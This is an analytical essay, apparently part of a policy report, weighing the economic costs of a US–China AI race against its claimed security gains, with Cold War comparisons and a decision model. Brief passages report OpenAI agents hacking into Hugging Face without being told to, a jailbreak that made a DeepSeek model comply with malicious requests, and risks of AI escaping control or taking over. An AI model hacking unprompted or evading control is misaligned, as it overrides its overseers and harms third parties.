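When a company stops using chips for frontier training, the benefit depends on who uses them next, and the same is true of the other resources a race absorbs. The low estimate of race-driven data-centre investment is $47 billion a year. The true cost is much lower if the money employs people and machines that would have been idle, and higher if it takes them from hospitals and factories that badly needed them. Slowing frontier development also has an opportunity cost, because it would postpone some of the benefits of AI.

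### Idle workers and scarce parts

Suppose a data centre pays an electrician $100,000 a year. If she would otherwise have been out of work and values her free time at $20,000, employing her costs society $20,000. If she would otherwise have wired a hospital whose owner was willing to pay up to $130,000 for her work, the cost to society is $130,000. The company records an expense of $100,000 in both cases.

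In a slump, a company can borrow savings that nobody else wants to invest. When the economy is busy, its borrowing pushes up interest rates until some other borrower gives up a project.

Price rises are a poor measure of displacement. Suppose factories can make 100 million memory chips this year, and phone makers would buy all of them at $10 each. AI companies then bid the price up to $30 and buy 20 million. If the phone makers would have got an average of $20 of value from each of those 20 million chips, the opportunity cost is $400 million. The phone makers also pay $1.6 billion more for the other 80 million chips, but that money is a transfer to the chipmakers.

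### Where the money would go

Private money that companies did not spend on AI would not automatically go to schools or clinics. If the six largest American data-centre investors cut their $785 billion of capital expenditure by 5 percent, they would have $39 billion to repay debt, buy back shares or invest in something else. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government might collect $8 billion more that year, because the companies would have less investment to deduct from their profits. It would later lose the tax on whatever the data centres would have earned, and the $8 billion would go to schools only if Congress chose to spend it on them.

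The comparison makes more sense for public spending. Weida (1998), in *The Economic Implications of Nuclear Weapons*, compared the price of one B-2 bomber with an extra $100 million for schools in each of 20 American cities. Congress controlled both budgets, so it could have made that swap. Weida, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, wrote that it rarely did so because secrecy hid the costs of weapons programmes, and regions that depended on the programmes for jobs defended them. By his account, the government ordered one more B-2 to support employment in Los Angeles, although the Air Force had not asked for it.

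China's government could redirect its chip funds more easily than the US government could redirect Google's profits, since much of the money comes from the finance ministry and state-owned companies. State banks' loans to chipmakers would be harder to redirect to something like a free clinic, because the banks expect repayment and the clinic could not repay them.

Even a government-funded build-up does not necessarily reduce social spending. Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) studied military build-ups in 164 countries since 1946 for the IMF. They defined a build-up as a rise of at least 1 percent of GDP in the two-year average of military spending. The typical build-up raised spending by 2.7 percent of GDP, and governments borrowed about two-thirds of the money. Social spending did not fall on average, but it fell substantially when governments paid for the build-up mainly by cutting other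 programmes. Public debt rose by about 7 percent of GDP within three years, leaving much of the cost to later taxpayers. In the meantime, some companies found it harder to finance investment when public debt was rising.

### What the AI boom has displaced

AI companies have made some goods scarcer. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) report in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* that US export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or stayed roughly flat. One reason is that AI companies invested far more than the chipmakers that supply them. The 46 percent rise in the average price of China's chip imports and the five-year wait for gas turbines fit this pattern.

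Much of the extra money goes to exporters. In South Korea, a large producer of memory chips, five companies accounted for 43 percent of export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. The displacement consists of phones that are never made and power plants that open late, which the price data do not measure.

The labour market has some slack, but not necessarily in the trades needed to build data centres. Aldasoro and colleagues find that unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 in countries well prepared to use AI, and stayed flat in the others. But a call-centre worker who loses a job cannot immediately replace an electrician on a building site, so there can be a costly shortage of construction workers even when unemployment among office workers is high.

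Evidence from bond markets suggests that AI has displaced little other borrowing so far. AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Over the same period, total bond sales by non-financial companies rose from about $2.1 trillion to $3 trillion, so companies outside AI also raised about a third more. They might have borrowed more still, or more cheaply, without the AI boom.

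*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) presents a model fitted to the investment that big technology companies have made and are expected to make. In the model, the prospect of an AI boom raises the interest rate on safe assets by about half a percentage point, and the extra return that investors demand on shares by about three points. A company outside AI that borrows $100 million would pay about $500,000 more a year. Race-driven spending is probably responsible for very little of this, because in models of this kind people who expect to be richer save less, which raises interest rates whether or not the two governments are rivals.

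Evidence also suggests that the boom has supported growth. Aldasoro and colleagues credit AI with offsetting some of the damage from trade tensions and higher energy prices. They find that total investment was higher in countries well prepared for AI, and conclude that business investment there did not come at the expense of housing or public projects. Those countries may have had other reasons to invest more, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each dollar spent on AI takes a dollar from another project.

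Spending of $47 billion is about 0.1 percent of the two countries' combined GDP, too little to affect national interest rates or employment much. Its opportunity cost is more likely to come from diverting a few scarce inputs, such as chips, turbines and specialised engineers, from other uses.

### The nuclear arsenal and the missile gap

The Cold War shows more fully what an arms race can waste, because historians can compare what the United States built with what it faced. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998), an audit for Brookings, estimates that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. That was about 29 percent of all military spending in the period, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in Issues in Science and Technology. Schwartz considers the total a minimum. Its least certain part is $1.2 trillion for forces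 that carried both nuclear and conventional weapons, which assumes that 15 percent of those forces' cost was nuclear. Assuming 20 percent instead would add $400 billion.

Schwartz does not estimate how much of this was waste, since nobody ever agreed on how many weapons deterrence required, but he concludes that at least "hundreds of billions" was spent on programmes that added little or nothing to deterrence. More than $400 billion was spent on air defences, much of it after officials had learned that Soviet bombers posed no large-scale threat. Even if all of that was wasted, it was only about 7 percent of the total. The rest includes weapons that probably deterred an attack and a great many whose contribution to deterrence nobody can establish.

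The missile gap shows how fear of a rival's future strength can lead to overbuilding. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States (*National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian), but Air Force intelligence put the number at about 50. Both figures were probably too high, since a later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, found that the Soviet Union had deployed only four launchers for its first such missile.

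The correction did not stop the American build-up, because officials were planning for the Soviet force they expected several years later. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara, who became Defense Secretary in 1961, explained how he chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000, and the head of the Air Force had cut that to 3,000. McNamara didn't know what Soviet leaders intended, so he estimated how many missiles they could build in seven years and chose a force that could survive an attack by that many. The Soviet Union built fewer than he had estimated, so the United States ended up with more missiles than it needed.

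In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 missile launchers on submarines. He said in a later interview that this superiority eventually provoked the Soviet Union into a massive build-up of its own. If he was right, some of the American money was worse than wasted, because it created part of the threat that the United States later had to spend money countering. But he also recalled three occasions on which the two countries came close to war, so the missile gap is evidence that the American arsenal was too large, but not that the Soviet Union would have kept to limits.

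Rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy also raised costs. Schwartz writes that the two services built competing weapons partly to deny each other a larger budget. Better relations with Moscow would not have removed that motive.

### The peace dividend

When the Cold War ended, many governments cut military spending, which let economists study where the money went. In *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment*, Davoodi, Clements and colleagues (2001) studied 100 countries from 1972 to 1994. They measured international tension by the number of nuclear tests each year and by the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of American scientists shows how close they think the world is to catastrophe. They measured regional tension by the military spending of each country's neighbours.

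Average military spending fell from 4.2 percent of GDP in 1972–85 to 3.5 percent in 1986–94. The study attributes 66 percent of the decline to easing international tension and 26 percent to easing regional tension. The 66 percent estimate may be too high because both measures of international tension are the same for every country in a given year, so the estimate could include the effects of other worldwide changes at the time.

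The study also finds that civilian programmes receive a larger share of the budget when military spending falls. A larger share does not always mean more money. Suppose a government spends 28 percent of GDP, including 4 percent on its military, which is roughly the average in the sample. It then cuts military spending by a tenth, or 0.4 percent of GDP. If total spending falls by the same amount, the civilian share of the budget rises from about 86 to 87 percent, even though civilian programmes receive no extra money.

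| Measure of international tension | Fall in total spending | Change in civilian spending |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | 0.87% of GDP | −0.47% of GDP |
| Nuclear tests | 0.17% of GDP | +0.23% of GDP |

The civilian share of the budget rises in both cases, but civilian programmes get more money only in the second. In the first, the whole dividend goes to lower taxes or less borrowing. These are calculations from the study's estimates, and the one based on nuclear tests is so imprecise that total spending may not fall.

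A peace dividend can also come through faster growth. In *The Peace Dividend*, Knight, Loayza and Villanueva (1996) estimate that military spending slows growth by reducing investment and directing resources to less productive uses. Their simulations suggest that cuts would substantially raise long-run output. By contrast, Balima and colleagues find that military build-ups left countries with more capital and higher productivity in the long run. The two findings may be compatible because pay and supplies make up about 80 percent of military spending in the NATO and EU countries with available data, while equipment and other investment can account for much of the increase during a build-up.

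Balima and colleagues also estimate that each extra dollar of military spending raises a country's total output by about a dollar, a multiplier of close to 1. At a multiplier of 1, the extra military output does not, on average, reduce other output. A build-up still has costs, because people have to work the extra hours and the government has to service the debt.

### What military research gives back

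Military research has produced jet engines, satellite navigation and the internet, so an arms race might recover some of its cost through new technology. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides the best evidence for this. It uses data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on a large sample of French companies. Because governments might fund industries that were about to grow anyway, the paper uses national swings in military research budgets, such as the American increase after the attacks of September 2001. These swings affect aerospace far more than textiles, for reasons that have little to do with either industry's prospects.

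A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own research by 5 to 6 percent. In American aerospace, $3 billion of military research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research. Companies in the same industry abroad also did more research.

This is strong evidence that military research does not simply replace private research in the same industry. It is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because some of the extra aerospace engineers may have come from carmakers, whose research would have suffered. The productivity gain was also small. American military research grew by a third from 2001 to 2004, which raised annual productivity growth by an estimated 0.005 percentage points. Moretti and colleagues caution that other kinds of public spending might do more for innovation.

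The space race did less for the economy than is commonly believed. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify American industries and counties that had specialised in similar technology before the race began, and compared them with others from 1947 to 1992. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says businesses in the favoured industries and counties grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the others. But neighbouring counties and other local industries did not benefit, and productivity hardly rose. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output, which suggests the programme displaced a good deal of other production.

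The two findings do not conflict, since a company can spend more on research without becoming much more productive. Kantor argues that the moon programme had this result because it combined existing ideas faster and added little fundamental knowledge. Race-driven AI spending probably has a similar effect when a company trains a model to match a rival's. Research on new methods could bring wider benefits, especially if companies publish it, but a race gives them and their governments a reason to keep it secret.

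### The cost of delay

Slower frontier development delays some of AI's benefits and prevents others, and this loss is the delay cost. The benefits are already large. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each of about 1,900 American users a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up chatbots and similar tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Half would accept about $11 or less, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the estimated total was $172 billion a year in March 2026.

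In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates that generative AI's value to its users had reached $183 billion by July, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The estimate is based on hypothetical offers of money to give up the tools, and it leaves out companies' profits, scientific discoveries and any harm the tools do. It may still be too low, because 12 percent of the users refused even $500.

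People would keep these tools under mutual restraint, so the cost of delay is only the value of the improvements they would have to wait for. From July 2025 to March 2026, the total value users placed on the tools rose by $56 billion. About $31 billion of that came from a higher average valuation per user, and most of the rest came from new users. From March to July, the average valuation fell slightly, and new users accounted for the whole increase. Better models therefore explain at most part of the growth, and much of it could have continued with the models people already had.

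Productivity gains could be worth far more than this. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median forecast of AI's contribution to productivity growth at about 0.5 percentage points a year. Collis cites forecasts ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 points to Goldman Sachs's 1.5. If these gains would continue for ten years and a pause postponed all of them by one year, output in each of the ten years would be lower by one year's gain. The table applies this calculation to the two countries' combined GDP of about $50 trillion, without discounting later years.

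| Yearly productivity gain from AI | Output lost per year | Output lost over ten years | Share of the gain at which the loss equals $47 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | $35 billion | $350 billion | 13% |
| 0.5 points | $250 billion | $2.5 trillion | 2% |
| 1.5 points | $750 billion | $7.5 trillion | 0.6% |

The last column matters most, because restraint on frontier models would postpone only part of AI's contribution to productivity. In the median case, delaying just 2 percent of that contribution by a year would cost as much as a year of race-driven spending, or $47 billion. Delaying a fifth of it would cost $500 billion, more than ten times as much. If an agreement saved $94 billion, as in the earlier illustration, the break-even share in the median case would rise from 2 to about 4 percent.

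On these figures, a pause at the frontier would probably cost more in lost output than it saved in spending, unless new models contributed very little to productivity over the next decade. Acemoglu's low forecast is probably out of date, since he made it in 2024 and models have improved greatly since. Investors seem to expect much more. Wachter and Wachter find that current investment is consistent with AI adding between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

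The share held back might be small for two reasons. First, many companies have barely begun to use existing models, and Aldasoro and colleagues describe a large number as waiting to see how the technology develops. If companies need five years to reorganise their work around today's models, a better one next year would add little to output at first. Second, an agreement would free chips for ordinary customers, some of whom cannot get enough computing power now.

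Medical advances could reduce the net cost of the race. Suppose a frontier model helped researchers find a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a pause delayed the treatment by a year, the lives lost would be valued at $1 trillion, using American agencies' figure of $10 million per life. Even a 5 percent chance of that delay would have an expected cost of $50 billion. This estimate applies only if existing models could not find the treatment and discovery were the bottleneck. If factories or clinical trials were the constraint instead, an earlier discovery might not bring the treatment to patients any sooner.

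## What security racing buys

A country might reasonably accept the costs of a race if racing protected it from its rival. Most published arguments for racing are American and concern the harm a Chinese lead could do. Supporters expect racing to bring a decisive advantage over China, better military and intelligence tools, stronger cyber defences, protection if China breaks a promise, bargaining power, and influence over the rules for AI. Some of these gains would be worth little if China would have accepted limits, and others hardly depend on China.

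### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for racing in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces such arguments to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that a country that controls it while its rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; that every other country's security then depends on who has that power; and that at least one rival is already racing or soon will be.

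If all four are true, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races avoids defeat if its rival also races and gains dominance if its rival doesn't. Some supporters of racing also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors ever more quickly, which would turn even a short lead into an enormous one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He warns that China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that AI would let an authoritarian government watch and punish its citizens without large numbers of human enforcers. It also argues that AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI could become a lead in other military technologies. According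 to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Trump has rejected calls to slow down on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead. Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

### Which gains depend on China

The last column of the table is a judgement about an unnecessary race.

| Promised gain | How a lead would produce it | What remains if China would have kept to limits |
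|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | The first superintelligence overwhelms the rival's military | Power over a country that would have held back |
| Military and intelligence uses | Better drones, targeting and analysis | Much of the value, against other adversaries |
| Cyber defence | Defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do | Most of the value, against criminals and third states |
| Protection against broken promises | A cheating rival has to catch up before it can overtake | Nothing, though neither side can know this beforehand |
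| Bargaining power | The leader has more to offer or withhold | Somewhat better terms |
| Setting the rules | Other countries build on the leader's models | Most of the value, through ordinary sales |

A decisive advantage in AI protects the United States from a Chinese advantage only if China would otherwise have sought one. In an unnecessary race, China would not have, so the advantage gives the United States only the power to dominate a restrained rival. A government that prefers mutual restraint does not want that power enough to race for it.

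Military and intelligence tools would also be useful against other adversaries, and many of them need only existing models. But some proposed uses give China a reason to race. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official reading that would have grounds to fear an American lead, even if the United States had no plans for war.

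A lead protects the country ahead against broken promises by giving it time to notice them. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and China secretly continues at full speed. China would gain half a month on the United States every month, so it would take 14 months to erase a seven-month lead. If inspectors could detect the cheating within three months, a lead of a month and a half would be enough. Inspection can therefore replace much of the lead, and the United States needs only to keep its existing lead to have this protection.

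Bargaining power is harder to assess. Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. A leader can offer to slow down or to sell chips, and a country that is well behind has good reason to accept. But a large lead also makes the leader less interested in a deal and the follower more afraid that an agreement would lock in its inferiority. Even if China would have accepted limits anyway, a larger lead could bring better terms, such as more access for inspectors.

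A country gains influence over AI rules largely by having its models used abroad. If hospitals and ministries in other countries build their systems on American models, they also adopt those models' safety settings and technical standards. The most capable model does not always win those customers. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Both countries could keep competing for customers under mutual restraint, so most of this gain does not require a race at the frontier.

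### Cyber defence as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine several into one attack. Anthropic says that, with the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic is describing its own product, and a count of fixed bugs doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. Still, this is the best available example of a lead in AI producing a security gain within weeks.

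The value of being first depends on how much defenders can repair before attackers catch up. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and developers can repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model seven months later, 300 flaws will still be open, compared with 800 if they get one after two months.

This gain would largely remain under mutual restraint, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind criminal gangs or other governments. Defence against criminals, however, depends on the lead over models that anyone can download, since users can remove their safeguards. Even intact safeguards may be weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its restrictions, compared with 8 percent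 for American models. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private. If they continue, defenders will have longer to prepare without any extra American spending.

Defenders also may not need frontier models to improve faster. If both countries stopped at the level of Mythos Preview, software companies could keep fixing the flaws that such a model can find. Attackers could eventually match it, but they would have no stronger model to use next. In a race, new models find new kinds of flaws, and companies have to start the repairs again.

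Frontier systems can also attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Racing may therefore improve defence against foreign hackers while making such an accident more likely.

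### How long the lead is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading American ones. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months", and called such estimates uncertain. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead, because some of the strongest models, such as Mythos Preview, are available only to selected users.

Test scores can misrepresent the size of the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a model that scores 96 percent could be two months or a year behind one that scores 98.

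The American lead in chips is much longer than its lead in models. In January 2026, Amodei put China "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers are very talented, but it attributes the short American lead in models mainly to the ways those developers have found around their shortage of chips.

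Distillation is the most direct of these. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. A company cannot copy a model before it can query it, so distillation can keep a follower close behind the leader but does not by itself put the follower in front.

Openly published models shorten the lead in a similar way, since a rival can download and study them. Chinese developers also get computing power from smuggled chips and from chips rented in foreign data centres. If these sources supplied computing power equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's output, they would match everything Huawei makes in 2026. Washington's November 2026 rule on renting should reduce that supply, but it doesn't affect the models that Chinese companies have already trained.

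A rival could end a lead overnight by stealing a trained model, which would spare it the cost of training one. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A longer lead also makes a model more attractive to steal, so some of the money spent on racing would have to go to protecting the models the rest paid for.

Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lengthen the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. That is plausible if computing power matters as much as the company believes, particularly now that AI systems help design their successors. But it is a forecast by a company that would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Graylin expects chip restrictions to have the opposite effect by driving China to develop alternatives sooner.

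### What a few months can do

Armed forces need time to turn a better model into a better weapon, which is often a reason for doubting that a short lead matters. Slow adoption delays an advantage, but it does not always shorten it. The period in which only the leader has a weapon equals

lead + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

If both sides are equally slow, their delays cancel out. The adoption times in the table are invented.

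| Case | American adoption | Chinese adoption | Sole use with a 7-month lead | Sole use with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool | 1 month | 1 month | 7 months | 24 months |
| Drone system, equal speed | 18 months | 18 months | 7 months | 24 months |
| Drone system, China faster | 18 months | 9 months | None (China is 2 months ahead) | 15 months |
| Drone system, United States faster | 9 months | 18 months | 16 months | 33 months |

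Slow military purchasing could erase a seven-month lead in models. The United States might gain as much by halving the time its forces take to adopt AI as by building the next model nine months sooner, and probably for far less money. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat the adoption of AI by national security organisations as a separate race.

Anthropic claims that a government can field a new model's military capabilities "in weeks, not years". This is believable for software that runs on existing equipment, such as hacking tools or programs that coordinate drones an army already owns, but much less so for new aircraft. Bauschard points out that someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the units. He suggests judging a lead by whether it changes what one side can do to the other, for example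 by letting it break into networks the other cannot defend.

By that standard, a few months of superior hacking could be valuable, because an intruder who gets in during that time may stay hidden after the other side catches up. The same lead would help little in a war over Taiwan that depended on ships, missiles and factory output.

An intelligence explosion would change these conclusions. If AI capability, on some simple measure, doubled every six months, a seven-month lead would make the leader's systems about 2.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make them 128 times as capable. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show why people who expect AI to build its own successors care about leads that would matter little in shipbuilding.

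### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei rejects both an all-out race and a pause. In September 2026, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with legal help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. The last step is meant to keep Chinese companies from speeding up while American ones slow down, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

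He also wants the largest possible lead over China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that a key part of slowing down is to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because the lead provides breathing room. To protect it, he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools, guard models against theft and penalise unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists these measures. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

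Aschenbrenner similarly wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. The logic is sound, but a lead provides only limited time. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese ones kept going, China would catch up after 14 months, and the slowdown would have delayed American progress by only seven months. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The present lead is too short to provide that much time, which would require either Chinese cooperation or the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

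The limit is looser if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose that half of China's speed comes from copying American models. If American companies halve their speed, China's falls by a quarter. China would then need 28 months to catch up, and American companies would gain 14 months for safety work. If distillation is as important as Anthropic says, the United States can slow down more than a simple count of months implies. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead at first, but Chinese companies would then slow down less when American companies did.

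Amodei's two aims also conflict because Beijing regards the measures that enlarge the lead as hostile. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese state media dismissed his proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Bauschard adds that a large American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

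### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the features that would make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race dangerous. To give one country a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the loser could still retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival might therefore attack the leading country's data centres before it finished building superintelligence.

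The rival would have no reason to attack if it did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. But advocates of racing assume that governments understand the stakes, and a project that large would be very hard to hide. If the rival expected to win, the race would be close and the United States might lose it.

Even if a project escaped attack, its builders could lose control of the AI. AI is hardest to control when its abilities grow suddenly, and a decisive advantage would require sudden growth. If the builders kept control, they would have enough power over their own country to escape its democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States would have to overcome the threats of war, loss of control and concentrated power, one after another, to win anything worth having.

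The danger of war is the most uncertain of the three. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless activity, and they note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government that saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in its rival's laboratories might take a similar risk.

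Advocates make a good argument that a large lead would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because the leading country could stop to test its systems, whereas a close race leaves no time for caution. This works only if the leader actually stops to test. Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its builders intended. American companies also compete with one another, so a large lead over China doesn't free any one of them to wait.

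Amodei considers AI mass surveillance and propaganda against a country's own people illegitimate. He also worries that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Laws against these uses would help, but a group that controlled a superintelligent system might be able to ignore them.

The best general reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that a dangerous race may still be better than restraint by one side. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that many people claim China would race regardless. If so, American restraint would leave the United States exposed to both Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control over AI. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on verifying that China is holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That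 looks doubtful, because frontier training and ordinary business use the same kinds of data centres.

### Doubts about dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning would bring complete dominance. Rendall and colleagues describe Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, the winner would still have to fear retaliation, and winning would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposed. An advocate of racing can answer that countermeasures take time to build, and that an advantage well short of dominance could still force concessions in a crisis.

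The critics add that the United States could lose the race, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American racing could create the Chinese challenge it was meant to prevent. An advocate can reply that China's intentions may change within a year anyway, while a country that has fallen behind may need much longer to recover. That is a good reason to keep the ability to race, but a weaker reason to start racing before there is evidence that China has.

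Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several routes to catastrophe, including AI that resists human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and a series of disruptions that societies cannot absorb. Because the routes rest on different assumptions, someone who rejects one still has reason to worry about the others. But slower development would not remove all these risks. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent under mutual restraint and 15 percent in a race, racing would account for only five of those 15 percentage points.

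### A lead without a finish line

*The Myth of the AI Race*, by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, argues that AI competition has no single finish line. Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to bring AI into the economy and to shape the world's technology, and a country could win one and lose another. Lawfare makes the same objection to the race metaphor. Anthropic agrees and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage.

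A lead is more expensive because the race has no finish line, so a country has to keep spending every year to stay ahead. If American companies stopped improving their models while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months, however much it had cost to build. The lead would provide real security while it lasted, but little benefit afterward.

The race has no finish line today, but the advocates' best argument for racing is that an intelligence explosion could create one. If an AI system improved itself fast enough, its owner might gain a permanent lead, and nobody can yet show that this is impossible.

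### A small chance of a very large loss

The case for racing does not require a decisive advantage to be likely. Suppose Chinese dominance would cost the United States the equivalent of one year's GDP, or about $30 trillion. At the low estimate, the six large American data-centre companies spend about $39 billion a year because of the race. That spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the loss by 0.13 percentage points each year. At the highest illustrative share, the spending is about $236 billion a year, and the required reduction is 0.8 points. Someone who doubts every step of Aschenbrenner's argument could still think it has more than a 0.8% chance of being right.

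However, the spending must produce the required reduction in probability, and its effect may be much smaller than the probability of the danger. If China had a 5 percent chance of achieving dominance and more American data centres left that chance at 5 percent, they would provide no protection. The same calculation could justify spending against almost any sufficiently terrible event, so it needs some evidence that the money would make a difference.

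The same calculation applies to disasters that racing makes more likely. If racing cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 3 to 2 percent but raised the chance of an equally damaging loss of control from 2 to 3 percent, the United States would have spent $39 billion and be no safer. With losses this large, the money hardly matters, and the choice depends on which probability changes more. *The Manhattan Trap* is most persuasive here, because the same sudden leap in capability would make both Chinese dominance and loss of control more likely.

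A Chinese official can do the same calculation about American dominance. If both governments act on it, each spends more and develops dangerous systems sooner, but the gap between them may hardly change.

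## Weighing the costs against the security gains

A government deciding whether to race does not know what its rival intends or exactly how much a lead would be worth. It can still work out how confident it would have to be in the rival's restraint for holding back to be the better choice.

### The decision table

Over one year, a country, for example the United States, faces a rival that is either willing to hold back if the first country does, or certain to race regardless. Theَ probability that the rival is willing to hold back is p.

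Racing costs C, which covers extra data centres and power, chip subsidies and lost trade. It brings a security gain, G, if the rival is unwilling to hold back. If the rival is willing, racing brings no security gain and does added harm, K, for instance because the rival arms in response or stops cooperating on safety.

| | Rival willing | Rival unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −C − K | G − C |
| Restrain | 0 | 0 |

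Each column compares racing with restraint against the same kind of rival, so the two zeros do not mean that restraint is equally safe in both columns. Restraint against an unwilling rival may be very dangerous, and G is the part of that danger that racing would remove.

The expected gain from racing is (1 − p)(G − C) − p(C + K). It is positive only if

p < (G − C)/(G + K).

Suppose C is $150 billion a year, G $500 billion and K $200 billion. Racing then gains $350 billion against an unwilling rival and loses $350 billion against a willing one, so the threshold for p is 0.5. A government that estimates p at 0.4 expects to gain $70 billion by racing, and one that estimates it at 0.6 expects to lose $70 billion.

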